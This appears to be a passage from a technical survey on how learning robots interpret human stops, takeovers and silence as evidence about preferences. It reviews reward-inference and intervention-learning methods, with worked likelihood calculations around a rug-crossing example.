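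Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, and they behaved as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues used this mismatch to replace each command with the one that would produce the movement the player seemed to want. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less.

The learner needs more than one task with known rewards. With only one, it can explain any behaviour by assuming that the person thinks every action leads straight to the goal. Even with several, the model of the physics the person imagined had at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous tasks. A supervisor's beliefs about what a robot will do next are harder to describe than beliefs about gravity, but the same approach could work. If the person has told the robot that one rug is off limits, each stop near that rug shows where the person expected the robot to go. The robot could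 use those stops to learn how people read its movements, and then interpret stops near other rugs.

It doesn't have to be certain of the answer. The mental model that Korkmaz and Bıyık train for takeovers assigns probabilities to the robot's possible actions, and our robot could do the same for whole routes. This table shows what it should believe after one stop, starting from 45% for A, 45% for B and 10% for C:

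| Chance that the person expected a crossing | A: the rug is bad | B: the rug is harmless | C: the paint is wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 7% | 86% |
| 10% | 35% | 5% | 60% |
| 50% | 80% | 3% | 18% |
| 100% | 98% | 2% | 0% |

Even a 10% chance makes a large difference, because someone who hates the rug would hardly ever stop a robot they expected to go around it. But the robot can't work out which row to use from stops alone, because a person who hates the rug and expected a crossing will stop it with probability 0.993, and so will a person who knows about wet paint and expected a detour.

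Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask how much an agent could learn if it did know what the person believed. They describe behaviour by its features, and assume that the person adds up the features, weighted by how much they like each one. For the rug, this gives:

judged value = (rug steps the person believes in) × (value of a rug step) + (arrivals the person believes in) × (value of arriving)

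The agent should therefore attach the person's verdict to three rug steps and an arrival, even if its plan contained no rug steps. If the person always expects three rug steps and an arrival, the verdicts constrain only the total of the two terms, and the agent can't tell how much comes from the rug. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Here, a few routes that stay well clear of the rug would be enough.

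Their work is purely theoretical. It concerns beliefs about what an agent has done, although the same algebra applies to what it is about to do. They concede that nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly, and propose adapting large AI models to approximate them.

### Showing the plan, or replaying it

It may be simpler to show people the plan before they decide, as in the driving system that displays a forecast of the car's path. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) surveys the screens, sounds and touch signals that robots can use to reveal what they have learned, and concludes that such feedback can improve people's teaching. It also lists measuring the person's understanding in real time as an open problem. This gap is serious here because showing the plan establishes what the person was comparing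 only if they looked at it, understood it and believed it.

Alternatively, the robot can change its behaviour to suit the person's predictions. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) models a supervisor who steps in whenever a robot leaves the region they consider safe, whether or not it is in real danger. The robots learn this region and stay inside it. In a user study, this significantly reduced needless interventions compared with a standard safety controller. Our robot would turn away from the rug a few steps earlier than it has to, and would therefore give up some good routes.

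After a person stops the robot, it can simulate what it would have done next and ask the person about it. Several systems already learn from questions about imagined behaviour. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), people judge trajectories from a learned model of the environment, so the agent can find out about unsafe states without entering them. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) applies the method in 3D environments, where the agent first builds its model by watching a person move around safely. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) collects people's preferences over imagined trajectories and their reasons for them.

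To investigate a stop this way, our robot would have to show the person two clips. If it shows only the detour and the person approves, it can rule out the wet paint but learns nothing about the rug, because the detour is worth +4 under both A and B. If it also shows the crossing and asks whether that would have been better or worse than halting, it recovers the comparison the person actually made. Since questions take up people's time, the robot could ask only about stops it didn't expect.

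The accuracy of the answers depends on the simulator. When the path of a simulated Waymo car ran into the recorded path of another vehicle, the company had to model how the other driver would have reacted. Schwall and colleagues warn that future models may give different outcomes.

### What else could the person have done?

So far the person could only press stop or do nothing. If they could also have steered the robot, they first had to decide which type of feedback to give. Jeon and colleagues call this decision the meta-choice. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, gives each of six feedback types its own choice set, and the meta-choice determines which set the person chooses from.

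Jeon and colleagues apply the Boltzmann rule twice, first to the type of feedback and then to the signal within that type:

P(type i) = exp(β₀ · average reward of type i) / sum of exp(β₀ · average reward of type j) over every type j

P(signal) = P(type) × P(signal, given the type)

The number β₀ measures how carefully the person picks a type. The average reward of a type includes the effect of the mistakes the person would make when using it.

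Suppose the person can either press the stop button or steer the robot around the rug. Steering is worth +4 under both A and B, and β and β₀ are both 1. This time the robot really is about to cross the rug.

- Under A, the stop button is worth −0.03 on average, because the person nearly always presses it. Steering is worth much more, so the person turns to the button only 1.7% of the time, and the probability of a stop is 0.017.
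- Under B, the button is worth 3.93 on average, because the person nearly always leaves it alone. The person turns to it 48% of the time but then hardly ever presses it, and the probability of a stop is 0.009.

The ratio in favour of A falls from 55 to 2, because someone who only minded the rug would have steered. A better explanation is that the person no longer wants the robot to arrive. If arriving by any route would lose 5 points, the probability of a stop is 0.986, and the ratio in favour of this explanation over A is 57 to 1. When the person had only the stop button, that ratio was 1. The coding-agent user who interrupted and then repeated the request settled the same question, because the repeated request showed that they still wanted the goal.

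The formula needs some changes before anyone uses it on real people. It groups doing nothing with the stop button and leaves out the person's effort, so under B it predicts that a contented person will steer the robot around a harmless rug 52% of the time. Jeon and colleagues note that they could add effort to the model.

They tested the idea in a simulated grid with lava, where the person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout every possible correction passed through lava, so switching the robot off was best, and a learner that took the meta-choice into account became more confident that lava was bad. In the other layout a correction was best, and the learner inferred from the unused off switch that reaching the goal mattered. It behaved better in new layouts than a learner that ignored the meta-choice, and the advantage grew with β₀. But when the simulated people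 chose the type of feedback at random and the learner assumed they chose carefully, its beliefs and behaviour became much worse. If they chose with at least moderate care, a wrong estimate of β₀ did little damage.

### Mild mistakes and reversals

To use the meta-choice, the robot has to know which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing the cheaper one beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

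The paper measures the effect of this mistake in simulations on four grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their choice set, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real set. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points. There were 24 cases of each kind of error.

The damage depended mainly on whether the best option in either set was available to the person. If it was, average regret was within 0.04 of zero, whether the robot's set was too large, too small or partly different. The paper proves that errors cancel out on average if the person would choose the same option from either set and each error is as likely as its mirror image. If the best option wasn't available, average regret was 0.23 when the robot's set included everything in the real one, and 2.06 when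 the two sets only overlapped. The median was zero throughout, so a few large losses, the worst of them 24.7 points, account for most of these averages.

In one example of such a reversal, the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed they were choosing between that route and several better ones, with none worse. The person therefore seemed to have picked the worst route available, and the robot concluded that they liked lava.

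The paper advises designers to err towards a large choice set, but Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, a person uses a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry coffee, but can't help spilling most of it. If the robot thinks the person could have kept the cup level, it will infer that they wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, with a perfectly rational person, a robot that overestimates the person's options may become certain of the wrong reward function, whereas one that underestimates them will at worst learn nothing.

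Their algorithm therefore compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones, such as a noisier version or one with fewer joystick movements. They tested it on three tasks that the controls made impossible to perform properly. Ten people each demonstrated every task three to five times. The algorithm estimated what people wanted more accurately than a method that assumed they could demonstrate anything, and participants rated it significantly higher.

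The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Adding an option worse than what the person chose does little harm, because the person would have rejected it anyway, but adding a better one is dangerous, because the robot will infer that the person turned it down. A designer who can't tell whether an extra option is better or worse is safer with the small set.

The four main kinds of error apply to stops as follows. The regrets come from the simulated demonstrations, so they are only a rough guide.

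| Robot's mistake | What it concludes from the stop | Average regret for this kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks that the person could have steered | Can't tell a hated rug from an unwanted trip | 0.04 |
| Adds a worse option, such as crossing the rug twice | The rug is bad, at twice the proper odds | −0.04 |
| Assumes that the person could have steered, when they couldn't | The trip is unwanted | 0.23 |
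| Replaces the crossing the person expected with its own detour | The detour is worse than standing still | 2.06 |

The bottom row shows the robot that was about to turn aside. The person chose between a halt and a crossing, but the robot assumes the choice was between a halt and the detour. The detour was the best option, but the person didn't know about it. Deliberately keeping the choice set small doesn't prevent this mistake, because the guarantee that Jonnavittula and Losey prove requires that the person really had every option in the robot's set. Even a set containing only "halt" and "my own plan" breaks that condition whenever the person expected the robot to do something else.

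## How have learning systems read silence, and what do people mean by it?

Suppose our robot drives across the rug while the person does nothing. To train the robot on that moment, a designer has to decide what the silence meant, and designers have made very different choices.

| Reading of the silence | What the robot does with the step | What it learns about the rug |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Leaves it out of the training data | Nothing |
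| Good enough | Marks it as acceptable | Crossing the rug is tolerable |
| Depends on the person's habits | Checks how this person responded to earlier successes and mistakes | Crossing is fine, or crossing is a mistake |
| No better or worse than usual | Leaves its behaviour unchanged | Only that this crossing was nothing new |

The systems that best illustrate these readings first appeared between 2014 and 2020, and newer methods still choose among them.

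### Leaving silence out

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let a car drive itself until a person judges that it has left the "permitted set" of safe states. The person then takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety and returns control. By this definition, silence means the car is in a safe state. But the car trains only on the person's actions, so its policy doesn't learn from silence.

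An imitation learner needs to know what the person would have done, and a silent person doesn't show it. An older algorithm, DAgger, got this information by asking people to supply the right action while the robot had some or all of the control. Kelly and colleagues argue that these labels are poor because people steer badly when the car doesn't respond to them.

In tests on a two-lane road with stationary cars to avoid, the method learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain imitation. Each round of training was meant to add 2,000 of the person's actions, but the last round produced fewer because the car seldom needed help. As a robot improves, people intervene less often, so a method that discards silence has less and less data to learn from.

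Discarding silence also leaves a gap in what the robot learns. Suppose that each time our robot drives onto the rug, the person takes over and steers it off. HG-DAgger will teach the robot to leave the rug, but the data contain nothing about the step that put it on the rug. The robot could copy every correction perfectly and still need another one on every run. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, prove this with a similar example with only two decisions.

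### Treating silence as "good enough"

Their own method, EIL, uses the whole run. It first appeared in 2020 in *Learning from Interventions*, a shorter paper by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues. EIL assumes that the person considers some actions good enough in each state. While the robot keeps to these, the person leaves it alone, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as it does anything else, they take over and bring it back.

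The robot learns a badness score for every action in every state, and always chooses the action with the lowest score. A fixed limit separates good enough from bad. Each part of a run constrains the scores in a different way, and training penalises violations:

| Part of the run | Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Silent steps, except the last few before a takeover | badness ≤ limit | max(0, badness − limit) |
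| The last few robot steps before a takeover | badness > limit | max(0, limit − badness) |
| The person's own steps | The person's action scores lower than every alternative | Sum of max(0, badness of the person's action − badness of the alternative) |

The loss is the sum of all the penalties, with an adjustable weight on those in the bottom row. Spencer and colleagues set the weight to 1 and the limit to 0. The limit can be any number, because the scores can shift to match it. After each run, the robot adds the new steps to all its earlier data and trains again.

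The published penalties have a loophole. They are all zero if the robot gives every action a score exactly equal to the limit, even though equal scores provide no basis for choosing an action. Requiring the scores to clear each constraint by a small margin would fix this. The loophole also weakens the paper's main guarantee, that the average loss of the best policy found approaches the lowest loss possible. The guarantee holds even if the only feedback is an emergency stop, but a low loss doesn't ensure good driving.

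### Why "good enough" is weaker than "best"

The car in Spencer and colleagues' experiments chose among 64 short manoeuvres. If silence meant that the chosen manoeuvre was the best, each silent step would impose 63 constraints, one for each rejected alternative. Taking silence to mean "good enough" imposes a single constraint, on the chosen manoeuvre.

The difference matters whenever a task has several acceptable solutions. Suppose our robot goes around the rug on the left one day and on the right the next, and the person is silent both times. If silence meant "best", the two days would contradict each other. Under the weaker reading, both routes are acceptable, but the robot can't tell which the person prefers. A robot that learned only from silence might therefore settle for the worst behaviour the person tolerates.

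Reading silence as "good enough" is still a strong assumption, because it requires the person to watch all the time, react at once and apply the same standard everywhere. If they miss a mistake, EIL marks it as acceptable and gives it the same weight as an action they inspected and approved.

### How many steps are suspect?

Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 robot steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. A step therefore counts as good enough only if the person doesn't take over during the next 15. The number comes from the car's planner, which looks 15 steps ahead, so the car has usually been heading for trouble for about that long when the person takes over. Sirius ignores the same number of steps, but to allow for an operator's reaction time.

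A window of the wrong length puts false labels into the data. Suppose the person takes over after step 7, when our robot has taken five steps on free floor and two on the rug. The robot distinguishes only between rug and free floor, and judges each surface by the majority of its labels, as it would under EIL's penalties with a margin added.

| Steps marked as bad | Free-floor labels | Rug labels | What the robot learns |
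|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 5 good, 0 bad | 1 good, 1 bad | Nothing about the rug |
| Last 2 | 5 good, 0 bad | 0 good, 2 bad | The rug is bad |
| Last 5 | 2 good, 3 bad | 0 good, 2 bad | Everything is bad |

More runs would help with the long window, since good labels from silent runs on free floor would soon outnumber the false labels. More runs wouldn't help with the short window if the person always reacts one step late, because each run would add one good label and one bad label for the rug. Spencer and colleagues state that a poorly chosen window makes performance decline smoothly towards that of HG-DAgger, but they give no measurements of this.

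### The driving experiments

The researchers tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car, first in simulation and then on a real track. In simulation, EIL needed fewer samples to learn than HG-DAgger, DAgger or plain imitation, whether the researchers counted only the expert's steps or all steps. But the simulated expert took over whenever its own badness score crossed a limit, exactly as EIL assumes.

A real person then supervised the car around a sharp right turn, for 24 runs of up to 70 steps. The table shows how much data each method needed before the car stopped colliding and how jerkily it steered at the end of training.

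| Method | Steps by the person | All steps | Final jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Person driving | – | – | 0.0114 |

According to the paper, these results corroborate the advantage seen in simulation, but the sample counts show the reverse. EIL needed 39% more of the person's driving than HG-DAgger and twice as many steps overall. Its benefit was smoother steering. HG-DAgger had trained mostly on abrupt recoveries, so the car wove from side to side, whereas EIL had also trained on the smooth stretches that the person had let pass. The comparison is only suggestive because it covered one driver and one corner.

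The simulations also varied how readily the expert stepped in, and learning was best at an intermediate level. An expert who intervened constantly kept the car from reaching states it could have learned from, and one who rarely intervened gave it too little information. In a separate racing game, the expert judged similar-looking states inconsistently, and both EIL and HG-DAgger stopped improving early.

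### Some trainers are silent about mistakes

EIL gives silence the same meaning for everyone, but studies in which people could both praise and criticise an agent show that the meaning varies. In these studies, silence means pressing neither button, which differs slightly from a supervisor not stopping an agent when they could have.

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked people to train a virtual dog to chase rats away from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds, the dog ran in one of four directions, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The researchers classified each session by what the trainer did more than half the time. Some trainers were volunteers, many of them from dog-training groups, and others were paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

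| Style | After a correct action | After a mistake | Volunteer sessions | Paid sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 | 10 |

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, first reported the volunteer counts in 2014. The counts are of sessions, from 105 people, although the paper labels them as participants. Reward-focused training was common, especially among volunteers who had trained dogs, but very few people used punishment-focused training.

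### The same silence, opposite conclusions

Loftin and colleagues built these styles into an algorithm called SABL, for strategy-aware Bayesian learning. It describes a trainer with three numbers. The chance of misjudging an action is ε. The chance of staying silent is μ⁺ after an action the trainer judges correct, and μ⁻ after one they judge mistaken. This gives:

P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε) · μ⁺ + ε · μ⁻

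P(silence | mistaken action) = ε · μ⁺ + (1 − ε) · μ⁻

With ε = 0.05 and the silence rates from one of their simulations, the same silence supports opposite conclusions:

| Style | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | P(silence) if correct | P(silence) if mistaken | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 6 for a mistake |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 6 for a correct action |

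A reward, by comparison, favours "correct" by 19 to 1 whatever the style.

If the agent knows only which group its trainer comes from, it can average over the styles. With these silence rates (and 0.9 for both in the inactive style), silence from a volunteer favours a mistake by about 3.5 to 1, compared with only 1.6 to 1 for a paid worker.

A supervisor who has only a stop button or a steering wheel can't give rewards, so μ⁺ is 1. Silence then never counts against an action, as long as the person judges correctly more often than not. Its strength depends on μ⁻, the share of noticed mistakes that the person lets pass. If μ⁻ is 10%, silence favours "correct" by 6.6 to 1, but if it is 90%, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1. The model doesn't explain whether the person let a mistake pass because they were patient, reluctant to intervene or briefly looking away.

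### Inferring a trainer's style

SABL must be given the trainer's style in advance. Its extension, I-SABL, infers the style from situations in which explicit feedback has already shown the right action. Suppose this feedback shows that one rewarded action was correct and one action that got no response was a mistake. The reward is 9 times as likely from a reward-focused trainer as from a punishment-focused one, and the silence is about 6 times as likely. Together they favour the reward-focused style by 55 to 1, so the agent should treat silence in a new situation as a sign of a mistake.

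In practice, the agent doesn't know for certain which actions were right, so I-SABL alternates between two calculations. It starts with a guess at the behaviour the trainer wants, and works out how well each combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ would explain the feedback so far. It then gives each action in each situation a score:

score = w₁ · (rewards − punishments) + w₂ · silences

The action with the highest score becomes the new guess, and the cycle repeats until the guesses stop changing. The weight w₁ depends on how rarely the trainer errs. The weight w₂ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for silence, averaged over the possible styles, weighted by how well each fits. It is positive if silence suggests success and negative if it suggests failure. With the numbers above and a clearly reward-focused trainer, two silences outweigh one reward.

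Loftin and colleagues tested this with simulated trainers who guided an agent through a grid. The agent had to identify the right behaviour from 192 possibilities. The table gives the average number of steps it took.

| Trainer's real style | Agent infers the style | Agent knows the style | Agent assumes balanced | Agent assumes the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 69 | 65 | 153 | Usually failed |
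| Punishment-focused | 76 | 51 | 191 | Usually failed |

An agent that assumed a balanced style in effect ignored silence, which more than doubled the training time. Assuming the opposite of the trainer's style was far worse, because the agent then treated each unpunished mistake as a success, or each unrewarded success as a mistake.

The same pattern appeared in the rat-chasing study with real trainers, where I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version of SABL that ignored silence. Most trainers in that comparison were reward-focused, so they left a lot of silence to learn from. The gain would presumably have been smaller with the paid workers, who were mostly balanced.

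I-SABL also assumes that the trainer's style stays the same throughout a session. In the first volunteer study, it did in 85% of sessions. The most common change, in 7% of sessions, was from reward-focused to balanced. One trainer rewarded every success at first and later only some of them, so silence after a correct action gradually stopped meaning anything.

### Telling people what silence will mean

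Perhaps a designer could avoid having to infer what silence means by telling people how the agent will interpret it. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried this with 26 volunteers, who watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one button for correct actions and another for bad ones. With no instructions about silence, the volunteers were silent about 30% of the time.

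The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone watched the same videos again in mirror image. An agent learned the game using each person's responses, and the table shows its average score over 1,000 games on two boards.

| Source of the feedback | First board | Second board |
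|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence meant "good" removed about 40% of the benefit of having a human teacher on the first board and about 70% on the second, while telling them that it meant "bad" made little difference. But the instructions also changed the standard for using the buttons. The "silence means good" group had to press the bad button whenever Pac-Man "could have done better", which encourages criticism of adequate moves. The simulated teacher also criticised adequate moves, because it had only one winning strategy and criticised any departure from it. Its scores were almost identical to those of the "silence means good" group.

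Cederborg and colleagues also kept the responses fixed and changed only how the agent interpreted silence. Counting silence as approval gave the best results on both boards, even with responses from people who had been told that silence meant "bad". This seems to contradict the dog-training study, where silence more often followed mistakes.

The videos probably explain much of the difference. They showed the experimenters' own games, and most of the moves were better than random. Cederborg and colleagues found that, with no teacher involved, an agent did better if it treated every move in the videos as good than if it treated every move as bad. Counting silence as approval may therefore have helped because the moves were good, whatever people meant by saying nothing. The virtual dog started with no knowledge and made many mistakes, so its trainers had more chances to stay silent after a mistake.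 An agent needs to separate the evidence that silence adds from how good its behaviour was already likely to be.

### No better or worse than usual

People also tend to give less feedback as an agent improves. This is a problem if the agent averages feedback as a reward and counts silence as zero. An action that gets one reward of +1 and then nine silences averages only 0.1, so the agent may abandon it.

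MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, propose that people judge an action against what the agent usually does. In their model, feedback follows the advantage:

advantage of an action = value of taking it − average value of the agent's usual behaviour

Once the agent always takes a good action, that action is its usual behaviour, so the action's advantage is zero and the person gives no feedback. The paper's algorithm, COACH, changes the agent's behaviour in proportion to the feedback. Silence counts as zero feedback, so the agent keeps what it has learned.

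Under this reading, silence is informative only when the agent departs from its habits. If our robot crosses the rug every day, the advantage of crossing is zero whether or not the person minds, so we learn nothing from silence. When the robot normally goes around the rug but crosses it for the first time, the advantage is −9 if each rug step loses 3 points and zero if the rug is harmless. Silence would then be evidence that the rug is harmless, although COACH doesn't use it.

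To test whether feedback depends on past behaviour, MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells. Each person saw the dog behave badly, passably or well for two rounds, then passably in the third. They responded to each step with a slider from −50 to 50, where zero meant doing nothing. For the first step of the third round, people who had seen bad behaviour gave an average of +9.8, those who had seen passable behaviour gave −18.3, and those who had seen good behaviour gave −10.8.

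Feedback clearly depended on what the dog had done before. But the middle figure is a problem for the advantage model. That dog was doing what it had always done, so its advantage was zero and the model predicts that people would leave the slider alone. Instead, they criticised it at least as harshly as people whose dog had got worse. People apparently object to behaviour that isn't good enough, even when it is no worse than usual.

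One of the paper's authors also used COACH to train a real wheeled robot in five behaviours, each in under two minutes. The author deliberately gave diminishing feedback, so the demonstration shows that the algorithm can work, but not how other people use silence.

### Announcing an action and waiting for a veto

A designer can also make silence easier to interpret by changing what the person is silent about. In an arrangement called SPARC, the robot announces its next action and carries it out after a short delay unless the person cancels it. The person therefore doesn't have to guess what the robot is about to do, at least for one action. SPARC treats an action that nobody cancels as acceptable. In an earlier test, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017, *Supervised autonomy for online learning in human-robot interaction*) found that robots learned faster and more safely this way than from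 explicit rewards.

In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) took SPARC into two primary schools, where a robot helped children with a game about food chains. The robot had 655 possible actions, which included moving animals on the screen, encouraging the child and explaining the rules. A psychology student supervised it with 25 children, and could accept its suggestions, cancel them or choose actions herself. The robot then worked on its own with another 25 children, and a third group of 25 had a robot that gave no help during the game.

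The robot learned to time its actions much as the student had. Children who had its help, with or without the student supervising, discovered more of the food chain during the game than children without it, but they did not learn more, according to the tests.

The student's diary shows why her vetoes were hard to interpret. Early on, she cancelled every suggestion to be sure of catching the unsuitable ones. Later she cancelled some to slow the game down. Near the end, she wrote that she still tended not to let the robot carry out its suggestions "even when they are valid". The numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions stayed roughly constant over the 25 sessions, though she found the work easier. Senft and colleagues mainly blame the frequency of the robot's suggestions, which left her too little time to judge them.

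Under these conditions, letting an action through can be more informative than a veto. Suppose she cancelled 90% of bad suggestions and 60% of good ones. A bad suggestion would then be only 1.5 times as likely as a good one to be vetoed, while a good suggestion would be four times as likely as a bad one to be let through. Another teacher might have dealt with the overload by letting everything through, and then silence would have meant very little.

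### Which readings later methods adopted

Later work on takeovers has mostly kept the first two readings. The driving methods PVP and PPL take their labels only from takeovers, as HG-DAgger did. Sirius copies most silent steps at a reduced weight, treating them as good enough to imitate but less valuable than the person's own actions.

MILE treats "good enough" as a matter of probability. It uses an intervention cost instead of a fixed limit, so when a person stays silent at a step, a serious mistake is unlikely but still possible. The hazard model of Baur and colleagues is similarly gradual.

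The idea of learning each person's style has had less influence on these methods. MILE uses an intervention cost set by hand, and the learner in Baur and colleagues' tests used an assumed rate of stopping. Both numbers serve much the same purpose as μ⁻ in SABL. I-SABL was already estimating μ⁻ from each trainer's record in 2014.

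## Why is a stop usually stronger evidence than silence?

A stop is usually stronger evidence than silence because people have to be paying attention to press the button, whereas silence can also occur when nobody is watching. If the supervisor is certain to be watching, silence is about as informative as a stop. In the one-move off-switch game the two signals can be exactly equal and opposite, and in the rug example silence is the stronger one. After step 4, a stop favours hypothesis A (each step on the rug loses 3 points) by 55 to 1, while silence favours hypothesis B (the rug is harmless) by 147 to 1. The Boltzmann rule alone therefore gives no reason to trust stops more.

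### Adding the chance that nobody was watching

Jeon and colleagues' formula for a stop has no term for attention. We add one below, and the calculations that build on it are also our own. To keep the arithmetic short, we give the person one chance to stop the robot per crossing, as in the freeze-or-continue model.

Let α, the attention probability, be the chance that the person was watching and able to step in. Let p be the Boltzmann probability that they stop the robot if so, and assume that an inattentive person never stops it. Then:

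P(stop) = α · p

P(silence) = (1 − α) + α · (1 − p) = 1 − α · p

To get the likelihood ratios, we compare the two hypotheses:

Ratio for a stop, in favour of A = (α · p under A) / (α · p under B) = (p under A) / (p under B)

Ratio for silence, in favour of B = (1 − α · p under B) / (1 − α · p under A)

Attention cancels from the first ratio, because only a watching person could have pressed the button. It doesn't cancel from the second. Suppose α is 0.3:

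- Under A, P(stop) = 0.3 × 0.993 = 0.298 and P(silence) = 0.702.
- Under B, P(stop) = 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.0054 and P(silence) = 0.9946.

The stop still favors A by 55 to 1, but silence favors B by only 0.9946 / 0.702, or 1.42 to 1. A robot that began at even odds would be 98% sure of A after a stop and 59% sure of B after silence. Silence is weak evidence here because, if the person hates the rug, 99.7% of their silences happen when they aren't watching.

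| Chance that the person is watching | Ratio for a stop | Ratio for one silence | Ceiling for one silence | Independent silences needed to match one stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55 | 147 | None | 1 |
| 99% | 55 | 59 | 100 | 1 |
| 90% | 55 | 9.3 | 10 | 2 |
| 50% | 55 | 1.97 | 2 | 6 |
| 30% | 55 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 12 |
| 10% | 55 | 1.11 | 1.11 | About 39 |

Silence can favor one hypothesis over another by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − α), where α is the probability that the person is watching. Even if the robot is about to do something terrible, the probability of silence is at least 1 − α, because the person may not be watching. Under the rival hypothesis, it is at most 1. In the rug example, silence is stronger evidence than a stop only if the person watches more than 98.9% of the time.

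Designers of recommender systems faced the same problem. A click shows that a user saw an item, but a missing click may mean that they disliked it or never came across it. Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, gave each pair of user and item its own probability that the user had seen the item. If someone never played a song that the model predicts they would like, the model treats them as probably unaware of it and gives the missing play less weight. On data about music, scientific papers, bookmarks and visits to venues, this matched or beat a leading method that reduced the weight of all missing clicks equally.

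The usual mistake is to read inaction as dislike in recommendation and as approval in supervision, but the correction has the same form in both. Liang and colleagues also found that performance was highly sensitive to exposure probabilities fixed in advance, so choosing a value of α for convenience is risky.

The cancellation requires attention to be equally likely under both hypotheses, and it may not be. In *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2021) studied why people keep the same prescription-drug plan under the US Medicare programme even when another would now suit them better. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that people were more likely to reconsider their plan if it had got worse, for instance because the premium had risen.

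A supervisor who hates the rug might likewise look up more often when the robot gets near it. If they watch 60% of the robot's approaches to the rug, and someone who doesn't mind the rug watches 30%, the ratio for a stop doubles to 110 and the ratio for silence rises to 2.5. Both signals become stronger evidence, but a robot can use the extra evidence only if it accounts for the difference in how often the two people watch.

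### Misses and false alarms

Two error rates determine which signal is stronger. The miss rate m is the chance that the person stays silent although A is true, and the false-alarm rate f is the chance that they stop the robot although B is true. The two ratios are then:

Ratio for a stop = (1 − m) / f

Ratio for silence = (1 − f) / m

If the person is more likely to stop the robot under A than under B, a little algebra shows that the stop is the stronger signal exactly when the miss rate m is larger than the false-alarm rate f. With full attention, the person in the rug example misses 0.7% of bad crossings and raises a false alarm on 1.8% of harmless ones, so silence is stronger. At 30% attention, the miss rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, so the stop is stronger. Inattention always makes the stop stronger relative to silence, because someone who isn't looking misses more bad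 crossings and raises fewer false alarms.

In the study by Wang, Wang and colleagues of robot arms sorting shapes, participants missed one arm's failures more often than they needlessly corrected its successes, so a correction was stronger evidence than silence. With the other arm, they made needless corrections more often than they missed failures, so silence was stronger evidence. The participants had nothing to do except watch one attempt after another, so they were probably more attentive than most supervisors.

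The takeovers recorded by Teegavarapu and colleagues look more like the first arm. We can calculate from their published figures for predicting takeovers that people took control at 17.5% of the moments when the robot's progress had stalled, and at about 4.6% of other moments. A takeover was therefore 3.8 times as likely when progress had stalled as when it hadn't, while silence was only 1.16 times as likely when the robot was making progress as when it had stalled. About nine independent silences would balance one takeover. These figures concern the robot's state, not the person's reward function, but they show how rarely people react even when something has gone wrong.

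### How silence adds up

Weak evidence can become strong through repetition, because the ratios of independent signals multiply. If the robot crosses the rug ten times in silence, and each time the person is watching with probability 0.3, independently of the other times, the combined ratio is 1.42 to the tenth power, or about 33 to 1 in favour of the rug being harmless.

But attention usually comes in stretches. Someone who has gone to lunch misses all the crossings during lunch. At the extreme, the person either watches every crossing or is absent throughout, and the probability of n silences in a row is:

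P(n silences) = (1 − α) + α · (1 − p)ⁿ

| Silent crossings | Ratio for B, attention independent each time | Ratio for B, present or absent throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 33 | 1.36 |
| 100 | More than a quadrillion | 1.07 |

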